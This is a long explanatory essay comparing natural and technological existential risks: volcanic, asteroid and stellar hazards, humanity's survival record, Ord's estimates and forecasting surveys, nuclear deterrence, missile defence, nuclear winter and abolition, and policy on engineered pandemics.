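Cassidy and Mani argue that governments spend far too little on volcanoes. Only 27% of eruptions since 1950 have had a seismometer near them, and only a third of those data have reached the global database of volcanic unrest. Volcanologists have been asking for a dedicated satellite for more than twenty years. Nobody knows where most of the large eruptions of the past 60,000 years took place, so dozens of dangerous volcanoes may be unmonitored. Mani told the University of Cambridge that hundreds of millions of dollars are spent on asteroid threats each year, though a volcanic catastrophe is hundreds of times more likely than an asteroid impact.

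Her comparison holds even for super-eruptions. Ord estimates about a 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid more than 1 km wide will hit Earth in the next century. A super-eruption is about 700 times as likely.

Money spent monitoring volcanoes reduces existential risk less than money spent monitoring asteroids. Cataloguing asteroids immediately lowers the risk of an impact, but a volcanologist who finds a dangerous volcano cannot rule out an eruption in the next century. Instruments can often detect rising magma weeks or months before an eruption, which is enough time to evacuate a region and perhaps to buy grain. This warning would save many lives in an ordinary eruption, but it would not stop sulphur from reaching the stratosphere.

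Cassidy and Mani therefore also want research into ways to change the eruption itself or remove the droplets afterwards. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory outlined a plan to cool the magma under Yellowstone by pumping water through deep wells. The cooling would take thousands of years, and drilling into a magma chamber could set off the eruption it was meant to prevent. Cassidy, Mani and the philosopher Anders Sandberg discussed the ethics of such schemes in 2023. For now, people can only prepare for a super-eruption, because they have no way to prevent one.

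No one could stop a nearby star from exploding either. A supernova or a gamma-ray burst, a brief and very intense beam of radiation, could strip away much of the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins estimate that such events happen once every 250 to 500 million years. The chance of one in an average century is therefore between 1 in 2.5 million and 1 in 5 million, which is far too small to affect the total.

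### What humanity's survival tells us

Adding up known hazards leaves out any that nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues build on Bostrom's point about humanity's long survival, using the length of that survival to estimate the risk of extinction from all natural hazards, known and unknown. The oldest fossils in Ethiopia that clearly belong to modern humans are about 200,000 years old.

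Suppose that natural causes give humanity the same small chance, μ, of extinction every year. The chance of surviving t years is then

e^(−μt)

If the yearly risk of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−200,000μ). Setting this chance to 10% gives 200,000μ = 2.303, so μ is about 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000. If the risk were much higher, we would have been very lucky to survive this long. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in a million.

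Snyder-Beattie and colleagues get lower limits if they count from older fossils in Morocco, or from the origin of the genus *Homo*, which includes our ancestors and extinct relatives such as Neanderthals.

| Record of survival | Length | Yearly risk if survival had a 10% chance | The same risk per century | Yearly risk if survival had a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 |
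| Modern humans, fossils from Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 |

The 10% is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the yearly natural risk were 1 in 87,000. The chance that the risk is higher than 1 in 87,000 also depends on how plausible high risks seemed beforehand. Someone who had thought every level of risk equally likely would put that chance at 10%, and someone who had leaned towards low levels would put it lower. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, because a natural risk of one in a billion would also fit the record well.

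### Could the record be misleading?

A species can look back at its history only if it has survived. Suppose a species like ours takes almost 200,000 years to develop science. Every such species that asks how long it has lasted will find a record of about 200,000 years or more, even if a hundred others died out before developing science. In that case, a long record is no evidence that the risk of extinction is low. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect.

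Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that a long record is still informative if science could have appeared early. Suppose that science appears by chance, with the same small probability every year, and that natural causes kill off species like ours after 1,000 years on average. The few species that develop science before dying out will typically do so within the first thousand years or so, because hardly any last much longer. Their scientists will find a much shorter record than ours do, so a risk that high remains very hard to believe.

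The effect on the limit is small. In the extreme case, where science is so improbable that it would take billions of years on average to appear, the chance of finding a record of at least t years rises from e^(−μt) to (1 + μt)e^(−μt). Setting this chance to 10% gives a limit on the yearly risk of about 1 in 51,000, instead of 1 in 87,000.

The objection works only if it was nearly impossible for science to appear early. For instance, if science needed exactly 195,000 years to appear, only the last 5,000 years of survival would be evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone who believes that humanity was this lucky has to explain why it could not also have been lucky enough to develop science sooner.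 Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

But tools and art are a long way from science. Farming, which came before writing and cities, began separately in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. The climate may have prevented it earlier, which would make the timetable less flexible than Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose. But humans could also have started farming during a warm period about 125,000 years ago, and they did not.

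Evidence from other species is more convincing, because their survival had much less to do with ours. The highest common estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000. Human-like species typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Even a generous count of mass extinctions gives 18 in 541 million years. All of these figures are well within the limit, which we would not expect if observer selection had hidden a high natural risk.

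### What the limit leaves out

The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. It doesn't cover nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, which are too new. It may not fully apply to natural disease either, because air travel can carry an infection around the world in a day. But it still helps in judging estimates of that risk. Anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous, and perhaps 870 times.

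The researcher Seth Baum, as reported by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, makes the broader criticism that early humans had no power grids or worldwide supply chains, so their survival does not show how a natural disaster would affect the weak points of modern civilisation.

The record is also evidence only about extinction. Humans have been farming for about 12,000 years, less than the average time between super-eruptions. They have very little experience of how a civilisation copes with one, and none of how it recovers. The limit on existential risk from natural causes is therefore looser than the limit on extinction risk, though nobody knows by how much.

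If we apply the limit for the genus *Homo* to super-eruptions alone, Ord's estimate looks rather high as an estimate of extinction. It implies that a super-eruption has a 1.7% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. There would have been about 118 super-eruptions in two million years, and if each had a 2% chance of killing every human alive, the chance of surviving them all would be about 9%. Ord's figure is therefore close to the highest that is consistent with the record, unless much of the risk comes from permanent collapse.

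### Ord's estimates

Ord gave these estimates in 2020 for the following hundred years. He meant them to have the right order of magnitude, and thought each could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. They allow for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks. His 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, described how the risks had changed but gave no new table of probabilities.

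| Danger | Existential risk over 100 years | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | |
| **All natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Higher |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Lower |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | |
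| Other technological risks | 1 in 50 | |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unforeseen technological risks | 1 in 30 | |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| **All technological risk** | **1 in 6** | |

(Ord counts naturally arising pandemics as technological because farming, cities and travel affect how they start and spread. Unaligned AI is AI whose aims conflict with humanity's.)

By these figures, technological risk is nearly 1,700 times natural risk. The total is close to the 19% chance of human extinction before 2100 that experts on global catastrophes gave at a conference in 2008, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because the people making them work in the same small field and read one another's books. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and climate change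 are too high.

### The forecasting tournament and later surveys

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to get better forecasts by having people with different backgrounds argue. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how it worked. The organisers recruited about 170 people, half of them experts on particular dangers and half superforecasters, who have a good record of predicting near-term events. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own type of group, then in mixed groups, and finally read other groups' arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

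These were the median forecasts of human extinction by 2100, which the tournament defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Cause of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |

Months of debate did little to bring the experts and superforecasters together, though they disagreed less about smaller catastrophes. Clancy reports that experts gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and superforecasters gave 4%. Those estimates differ by a factor of about 2.5, compared with a factor of a hundred for extinction from the same cause. The two groups seem to have disagreed mainly about whether a terrible pandemic could kill everyone, and much less about whether one would happen.

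The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, paid participants for accuracy on questions that would be resolved by 2024 or 2030, and for predicting other participants' answers. It could not reward correct forecasts of extinction, because no one would be alive to be paid. In 2025 it checked the short-term forecasts and found that the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, though both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. More accurate forecasters did not hold noticeably different views on extinction from less accurate ones. The check therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's extinction estimates.

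Surveys since then have focused on AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one in which 2,778 published AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10% or more. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, Severin Field found that those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Understanding the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. Neither survey covered volcanoes or asteroids, so they don't show how AI researchers would rank AI against natural dangers.

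### If the judgements are much too high

Researchers estimate the rates of impacts, eruptions and stellar explosions by counting past events. Estimating the consequences for humanity takes some judgement, but the record of survival limits how severe those estimates can be. For technological risks, even the probability of the event is mostly judgement. Nuclear war has a history of near misses, and climate change has detailed physical models, but there has never been a superintelligent AI or an extinction-level pandemic from a laboratory, so there are no past cases of either to count.

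If Ord's technological estimates are all ten times too high, the total falls from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 60, still more than 160 times his estimate of natural risk. If they are a hundred times too high, the total is 1 in 600, about 17 times natural risk. Natural risk would be larger only if the technological estimates were well over a thousand times too high.

The order of the individual dangers is less secure. With a tenfold error, nuclear war and climate change each have the same risk as eruptions, and with a hundredfold error they have only a tenth of it. AI and engineered pandemics stay ahead of eruptions even then, at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000. But the superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens, 0.01%, is more than 300 times lower than Ord's and equal to his figure for eruptions. (It covers only extinction, while his also includes permanent collapse.)

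The 200,000-year record of our own species allows a natural risk of at most 1 in 870 per century. That is not much below the technological risk of 1 in 600 we would face if Ord's estimate were a hundred times too high. Someone who thinks Ord is that far off, and that natural risk is as high as the record allows, should regard the two risks as about equal. That view of natural risk is very pessimistic, given how rare extinctions are among other mammals.

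Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a reason to think that technological risk is higher than natural risk. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. Both numbers are guesses, but the example shows that modest assumptions about a technological danger can be enough to put its risk above the natural one.

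### Does a larger natural risk excuse a smaller artificial one?

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) rejects what he calls the argument of dominant risk, the idea that a new technology is acceptable if it adds less risk than nature does. People may be tempted to use this standard because humanity has always lived with natural risk.

Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create a strangelet, a particle of exotic matter that could convert everything it touched into the same kind of matter and eventually consume Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also calculated upper limits on the risk from the Moon's survival through billions of years of similar collisions with cosmic rays, and from how rarely stars explode. One group put the limit at 1 in 50 million over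 the collider's ten years.

People involved in the decision discussed an "asteroid test" for such figures. An asteroid 10 km wide hits Earth about once in 100 million years. If humanity would survive at most nine in ten of these impacts, the natural risk of extinction is between one in a billion and one in 100 million a year. An artificial risk would pass the test if it was smaller than about one in a billion a year.

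Kent asks why one danger should justify adding another that people could easily avoid. Everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year against their will could not defend itself by saying that natural deaths far outnumber the deaths it caused. He adds that the asteroid risk is avoidable too.

He suggests comparing the risk with what regulators already allow. British rules on radioactive waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of serious harm, typically to fewer than ten people, below about one in a million. For the same expected number of deaths, the risk of killing all six billion people then alive would have to be roughly a billion times smaller, or about one in 10^15 a year. That limit is a million times stricter than the asteroid test, without counting future generations.

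Another fault of the test is that its result depends on which natural danger we choose. If we used Ord's figure for eruptions, a new technology could pass with a risk of one in a million a year, a thousand times what the asteroid test allows. If astronomers found every large asteroid and showed that none would hit, the asteroid test would become much stricter, even though the technology had not changed. Also, a thousand technologies that each just passed would together add a thousand times the risk permitted for one.

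Kent admits that many thoughtful people accept some version of the argument, and that his own reply is brief. A related principle is sensible. When money is short, people should not spend it on reducing a tiny artificial risk if the same money would remove a larger natural one. That principle can guide spending on safety, but it does not justify creating a new danger. A dangerous experiment might still be worth doing if its benefits were large enough, but someone has to show that they are, and Kent argues that nobody had done so for the collider.

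### Why the largest risk is not always the first priority

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that people with limited resources may do better to work on technological risks than on natural ones, though they allow that cheap ways of reducing natural risk may still be worth the money. The size of a risk limits how much people could gain by removing it, but the actual gain also depends on how much of the risk they can remove and what that costs.

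Suppose that one danger has a risk of 1 in 10 and that $10 billion would lower it by a hundredth of its size. The total risk falls by about 0.1 percentage points, or 0.01 points per billion dollars. Another danger has a risk of 1 in 10,000, and $500 million would remove it completely. That lowers the total by only 0.01 points, but at 0.02 points per billion dollars it is twice as good a use of money. (Both sets of figures are invented.)

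Asteroids were a small danger of this second kind, and the remaining risk is now so low that further spending can achieve little. Super-eruptions are a larger danger that nobody can remove, so the best available measures reduce deaths afterwards. Such measures can be better value than the size of the danger suggests if they have been neglected, because the first seismometer on a volcano is worth more than the tenth.

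Large eruptions, asteroid impacts and perhaps nuclear wars would all ruin harvests by blocking sunlight. Food reserves, cold-tolerant crops and plans for sharing the remaining food would help after any of them, so a government can start preparing without knowing which is most likely.

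## Nuclear war

People could dismantle every nuclear weapon they have built, but no state can remove the danger alone, because the weapons that threaten it belong to other states. South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It dismantled its six bombs around 1990, but the risk of a nuclear war between other states stayed the same. A state can try to protect itself with more weapons or missile defenses, but its rivals are likely to respond.

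### Deterrence and the security dilemma

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate so destructively that no state could gain from attacking. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive the attacker's first strike, so states hide missiles in submarines or bury them in hardened silos. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a first strike a second-strike capability. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, suggest that protecting this capability is perhaps the most important reason nuclear states keep modernising their arsenals.

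Measures that make one state feel safer can make another less safe. The second state responds, and both may end up worse off even if neither wanted to attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. For example, a state may put ten warheads on each missile to be sure that some get past an opponent's defences. But one such missile could also destroy up to ten of the opponent's silos, so in a crisis the opponent may feel pressure to launch its missiles before it loses them.

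Russia and the United States keep missiles on high alert for this reason. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are ready to launch at short notice. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, which leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. In *#72*, an interview with Ord, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) mention a US airman's account of a false alarm in 1962. He claimed that two airmen ran through a tunnel to another launch site with orders to shoot a lieutenant if he kept refusing to abort a launch.

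A state can lower the risk of an accidental nuclear war by taking its own missiles off high alert, but it cannot prevent a false alarm in a rival state.

### Why a shield can lead to more warheads

Suppose an opponent has 100 warheads and a missile defence stops 90% of them, so ten get through. If the opponent then builds up to 1,000 warheads, 100 get through, as many as before the defence existed. Both sides have spent a great deal of money, and if the defence works less well than its builders hoped, the danger is greater than before.

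An opponent with no plans to attack still has a reason to respond to a missile shield, because a shield works best against a weakened retaliation. Suppose the defender strikes first and destroys 90 of the opponent's 100 warheads. The shield then faces only ten, and stops nine.

| Situation | Warheads that get through if the opponent has 100 | Warheads that get through if the opponent has 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
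| Full attack, no shield | 100 | 1,000 |
| Full attack, shield stops 90% | 10 | 100 |
| Full attack, shield stops only 50% | 50 | 500 |
| Retaliation after losing 90%, no shield | 10 | 100 |
| Retaliation after losing 90%, shield stops 90% | 1 | 10 |

An opponent would have less reason to build more warheads if each one cost more than the defence needed to stop it. In 1985, Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, made this cost advantage a condition for deploying a missile defence.

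The current US programme, Golden Dome, is very far from meeting it. President Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack in January 2025. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that such a system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in space account for about 70% of the purchase cost, or roughly $700 billion. According to New Space Economy, CBO assumed 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched almost at once.

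That comes to about $70 billion for each missile. Even the new American Sentinel missile, which is far over budget, costs about $350 million for each one deployed, by the Pentagon's 2024 estimate. Defending against 20 missiles launched at once from the same area would take roughly twice as many satellites, because only a few satellites are within range at any moment.

The Pentagon's estimate for Golden Dome is $185 billion, much lower than CBO's. CBO's David Mosher told senators in September 2026 that the two estimates are for different systems and that a smaller system could cost less than his office's estimate, according to MeriTalk's *Sen King*. The first stage, due by 2028, is supposed to deter a surprise strike on America's leaders or a limited attack by a state such as North Korea, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*.

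There is a reasonable case for a small shield. Threats of retaliation cannot deter an accident, and a single missile launched by mistake could carry five to ten warheads, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. But a shield that could stop a dozen missiles launched by accident could also stop a dozen that survived a first strike, so other states cannot be sure of its purpose. CBO thought a national system might defeat small raids by a major power but might also prompt that power to make them larger, as Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system could cost* reports.

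The United States may never build the space interceptors. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes doubts among the Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027, and the programme's director has said he will drop the interceptors if they cost too much. But Russia and China plan their forces years ahead, so they may build more warheads to overcome the shield even if Congress never pays for it.

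### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

Nine states had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, by Kristensen and Korda's estimate.

| State | Usable warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 |
| United States | about 3,700 |
| China | 620 |
| France | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 225 |
| India | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 |

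The world has 12,187 nuclear warheads, including retired ones. The total is still falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling old weapons, but it will probably start to rise in the coming years, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. China is adding warheads faster than any other country, and in March 2026 France's president ordered an increase in French warheads.

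New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, and that Trump ignored the offer.

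The US government wants China in any new treaty. *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) reports that China refuses because its arsenal is so much smaller, and that Russia says British and French weapons should count too. Each side has a point, because a limit that looks fair between two states can look dangerous to either of them if a third is free to build, and equal limits for all three would either let China expand its arsenal sixfold or require the US and Russia to cut most of their weapons.

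Negotiators agreed in February that new talks were urgent. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. In November Trump, Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no talks on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

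Russia and the United States can exceed the old New START limits by putting more warheads on their existing missiles, and SIPRI expects both to increase their deployments. The treaty's expiry also ended the official declarations of deployed forces that Kristensen and Korda used for their estimates, and military planners tend to assume the worst when they cannot count an opponent's warheads.

### From burning cities to famine

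Blast, heat and radiation would kill people near the explosions. The danger to the rest of the world would come mainly from smoke. Burning cities produce soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, so the soot rises further. If it reaches the stratosphere, it can cool the ground for years, as volcanic sulphur does. In the 1980s, scientists named the most severe version of this cooling "nuclear winter".

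The most detailed estimates of the resulting famine come from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*. They put different amounts of soot into a climate model and calculated the effects on crops and fish. They then estimated how many people would have no food by the end of the second year, assuming international food trade stopped.

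| War | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small warheads | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger warheads | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| Russia and the United States with allies, 4,400 warheads | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

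These figures depend heavily on the amount of soot, which Xia and colleagues took from earlier work. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, modelled the fires themselves in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. For a war with 100 small warheads, they found the fires would produce 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million tonnes in the table. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain would soon wash it out, so the cooling was much smaller. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes high in the atmosphere, their climate model gave similar results to earlier studies. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how high the soot would rise.

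Robock and colleagues replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos fires had too little to burn. A dense city centre holds much more fuel than a suburb, and a hotter fire sends its smoke higher. Tarshish and Romps (2022) found in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* that water vapour condensing in the smoke releases enough heat to carry it much higher than models of dry air suggest. But moisture also produces rain, which washes some of the soot out of the air, as it did when black rain fell on Hiroshima after the bombing in 1945.

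Forest fires partly support the idea that smoke lifts itself. In 2017, fires in western Canada sent about 300,000 tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and it rose from 12 km to 23 km within two months. But this was less than a tenth of the smoke from the smallest war in the table, and nobody has observed a modern city burning in this way.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), by a committee of the US National Academies, reviews existing research but does no modelling of its own and does not estimate deaths. The committee concluded that models often poorly predict how high smoke from intense city fires would rise, and that the removal of soot by rain is a major unknown. It also criticised studies that assume states would fire all their warheads, when about half is more likely. For a large war between major powers, it suggested that researchers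 assume 2,000 warheads.

If the amount of soot were proportional to the number of warheads, using 2,000 warheads instead of 4,400 would produce 68 million tonnes. That is still more soot than in the second row of the table, where 2.5 billion people have no food. Reducing the number of warheads therefore does much less to rule out a worldwide famine than showing that the soot would stay low.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories mostly do not. He argues that the laboratories benefit from policies that a severe nuclear winter would discredit, since even a successful first strike might then starve the attacker's own people. Many of the university scientists want disarmament. These interests are a good reason for the two groups to test their models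 together, but according to Ross, the weapons laboratories have not tried to do so. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

### Why some people would survive

Even the worst case in the table leaves about a billion people with food. Most researchers therefore think nuclear war could be an unprecedented global catastrophe but is unlikely to cause extinction. Robock, whose models predict some of the most severe effects, has said it is hard to think of a scenario in which nuclear war would kill everyone.

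Ord argues in *The Precipice* that New Zealand and parts of Australia would probably escape direct attack and the worst of the cold, mainly because of their geography. Most of the likely targets are in the northern hemisphere, and the sea keeps nearby land from cooling as much as the middle of a continent. He sees little reason why these areas should not keep most of their technology and institutions. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) compared island countries and also found Australia and New Zealand the best placed. Both grow far more food than they eat.

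Radioactive fallout would not reach everyone. It is most intense downwind of explosions near the ground, and it fades quickly. Radiation falls to about a tenth of its one-hour level seven hours after an explosion, and to about a hundredth after two days.

A country with enough food could still struggle if it ran out of imported fuel, medicines and machine parts. Survivors might never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or might rebuild it under a much worse government. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for existential risk from nuclear war covers these possibilities as well as extinction. He attributes far more existential risk to war between great powers as a whole, so he must think most of it comes from effects other than nuclear war, such as the development of new weapons.

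### What abolition would achieve

Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon. The United States had two warheads at the end of 1945, about 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. A country rebuilding a dismantled arsenal would start with much more knowledge than the United States had in 1945, and perhaps with working reactors and a supply of plutonium.

Supporters of abolition answer that rearmament takes time, so a false alarm could at worst start a rearmament programme, which leaders would have weeks to call off. No warhead could explode by accident, and no officer could launch one without permission. Jonathan Schell argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that the ability to rebuild would itself deter cheating, because a state that secretly made a few bombs would know that its rivals could soon make their own.

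Nuclear war also threatens countries that have no part in it. Ross reports that the prospect of worldwide climate damage was an important reason for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), Thomas Schelling, an economist and a founder of deterrence theory, replied to the case for abolition. He expected a dozen countries to keep plans to rebuild their arsenals at short notice and to destroy their rivals' nuclear facilities first. Any serious crisis could then start a race to rearm. Ten extra warheads make almost no difference to Russia or the United States today, but in a disarmed world the first state to have ten could threaten everyone else. If nuclear weapons have helped prevent large conventional wars, abolition might also make those wars more common, and states would be most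 likely to rearm during one.

If nuclear states disarmed, inspectors could not be certain that every weapon was gone. In 2012 the US Department of Energy reported a gap of 2.4 tonnes between the plutonium in its records and the amount it had measured. Most of this probably reflects waste and old measurement errors, but it would be enough for 300 bombs at 8 kg each, the benchmark international inspectors use.

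The disagreement is largely about how often a crisis would lead to rearmament and how often rearmament would lead to war. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that today's arsenals carry a 0.5% chance of nuclear war each year, or 39% over a century. Suppose also that a disarmed world would have a serious crisis every 20 years, that one crisis in ten would start a race to rearm, and that one race in ten would end in nuclear war. The risk would then be 5% per century. If instead every crisis started a race and a quarter of the races ended in nuclear war, the risk would be 76%. There has never been a disarmed world whose leaders all knew how to make the bomb, so there is little historical evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

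Abolition could reduce existential risk even if Schelling was right about the crises. A war fought with a few newly built bombs would kill enormous numbers of people but produce far less soot than a war with thousands of warheads. This advantage would disappear if the war lasted long enough for countries to rebuild their arsenals.

States could also cut their arsenals to a few hundred warheads each and stop there. They would keep a deterrent, and a state that secretly built ten more would gain little. But a missile defence system that stops 50 warheads matters much more to a state with 200 than to one with 4,000, so Russia and China would be unlikely to accept such cuts without limits on missile defence.

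## Engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic would start with a pathogen, a microbe that causes disease, that people had altered or built and then released, deliberately or by accident. Making pathogens doesn't require plants that are hard to hide, as making the plutonium or enriched uranium for nuclear weapons does. Pathogens multiply by themselves, and biologists can make some viruses from a genetic sequence without having a sample. The danger grows with the number of people able to make an engineered pathogen. Estimates of it range from the superforecasters' 0.01% chance of extinction by 2100 to Ord's 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe.

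### Smallpox and horsepox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, but nobody has caught it since 1978. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Smallpox* describes how the agency stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, cleared Latin America in four years and Asia in another four, and finished in Somalia. An independent commission certified the eradication in December 1979, and WHO's member states accepted it in May 1980. Smallpox was easier to eradicate than most diseases would be, because it infects only humans, its rash makes cases easy to find, and one dose of vaccine protects for years.

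The last person to die of smallpox, Janet Parker, caught it from a laboratory in Birmingham, England. She worked one floor above the laboratory and died in September 1978 despite having been vaccinated in 1966, according to the history magazine Origins.

Two high-security laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States, still keep live smallpox virus. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* warns that secret stocks may exist elsewhere. In 2014 a scientist clearing out a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. The Soviet Union, which had first proposed worldwide eradication, secretly prepared smallpox as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, who helped run its programme. Countries stopped routine vaccination once the disease was gone, so most people now have no immunity, and a release today could spread much further than one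 in 1970.

Destroying every vial of smallpox would not eliminate the risk, because someone might still re-create the virus. In 2018 a Canadian team published its re-creation of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to threaten people. Wright reports in *Bioterror threat* that the virus had apparently died out and that the team rebuilt it from DNA ordered online. The team wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics replied that existing vaccines were good enough, and that publishing the work made it easier for someone to re-create smallpox itself.

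The critics may have been right about publication, but the possibility of recreating the virus did not depend on that one paper. Eradication ended smallpox, which had been killing people every year, but people could still bring the virus back, and their ability to do so will probably improve.

### Vaccines and control lists

Some defences, most notably vaccines, target a particular pathogen. The United States is well defended against smallpox because it holds enough vaccine for its whole population. For a new pathogen, scientists must first develop a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later. By one estimate, vaccines then prevented nearly 20 million deaths in a year.

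The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the time it takes to develop a vaccine to 100 days. That would save many lives, but 100 infections that double every week would grow to about 2 million in that time. The vaccine would then have to reach people, and someone designing a pathogen might try to make existing vaccines ineffective against it.

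A control list restricts who may hold or work on named pathogens. It can make theft and careless research less likely, but only for pathogens that officials have thought to include. The US government has begun to move away from this approach. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the rules announced in July 2026 base oversight on a judgement of what the research could lead to, rather than on a limited list.

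The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for re-creating an eradicated or extinct pathogen, and for work that could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible where the consequences for society could be serious. A broad rule can cover unknown pathogens, but reviewers have to predict what an experiment will produce. The policy is also mostly a condition on federal funding, and according to a footnote, stopping all such work in the United States would take new legislation. Other countries can still allow the work.

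### Finding an outbreak early

General defences work against most pathogens, including unknown ones. A state can adopt them without anyone else's agreement, and they are much less likely than a missile shield to alarm its rivals, because measures such as cleaner air in schools do not help it attack another country.

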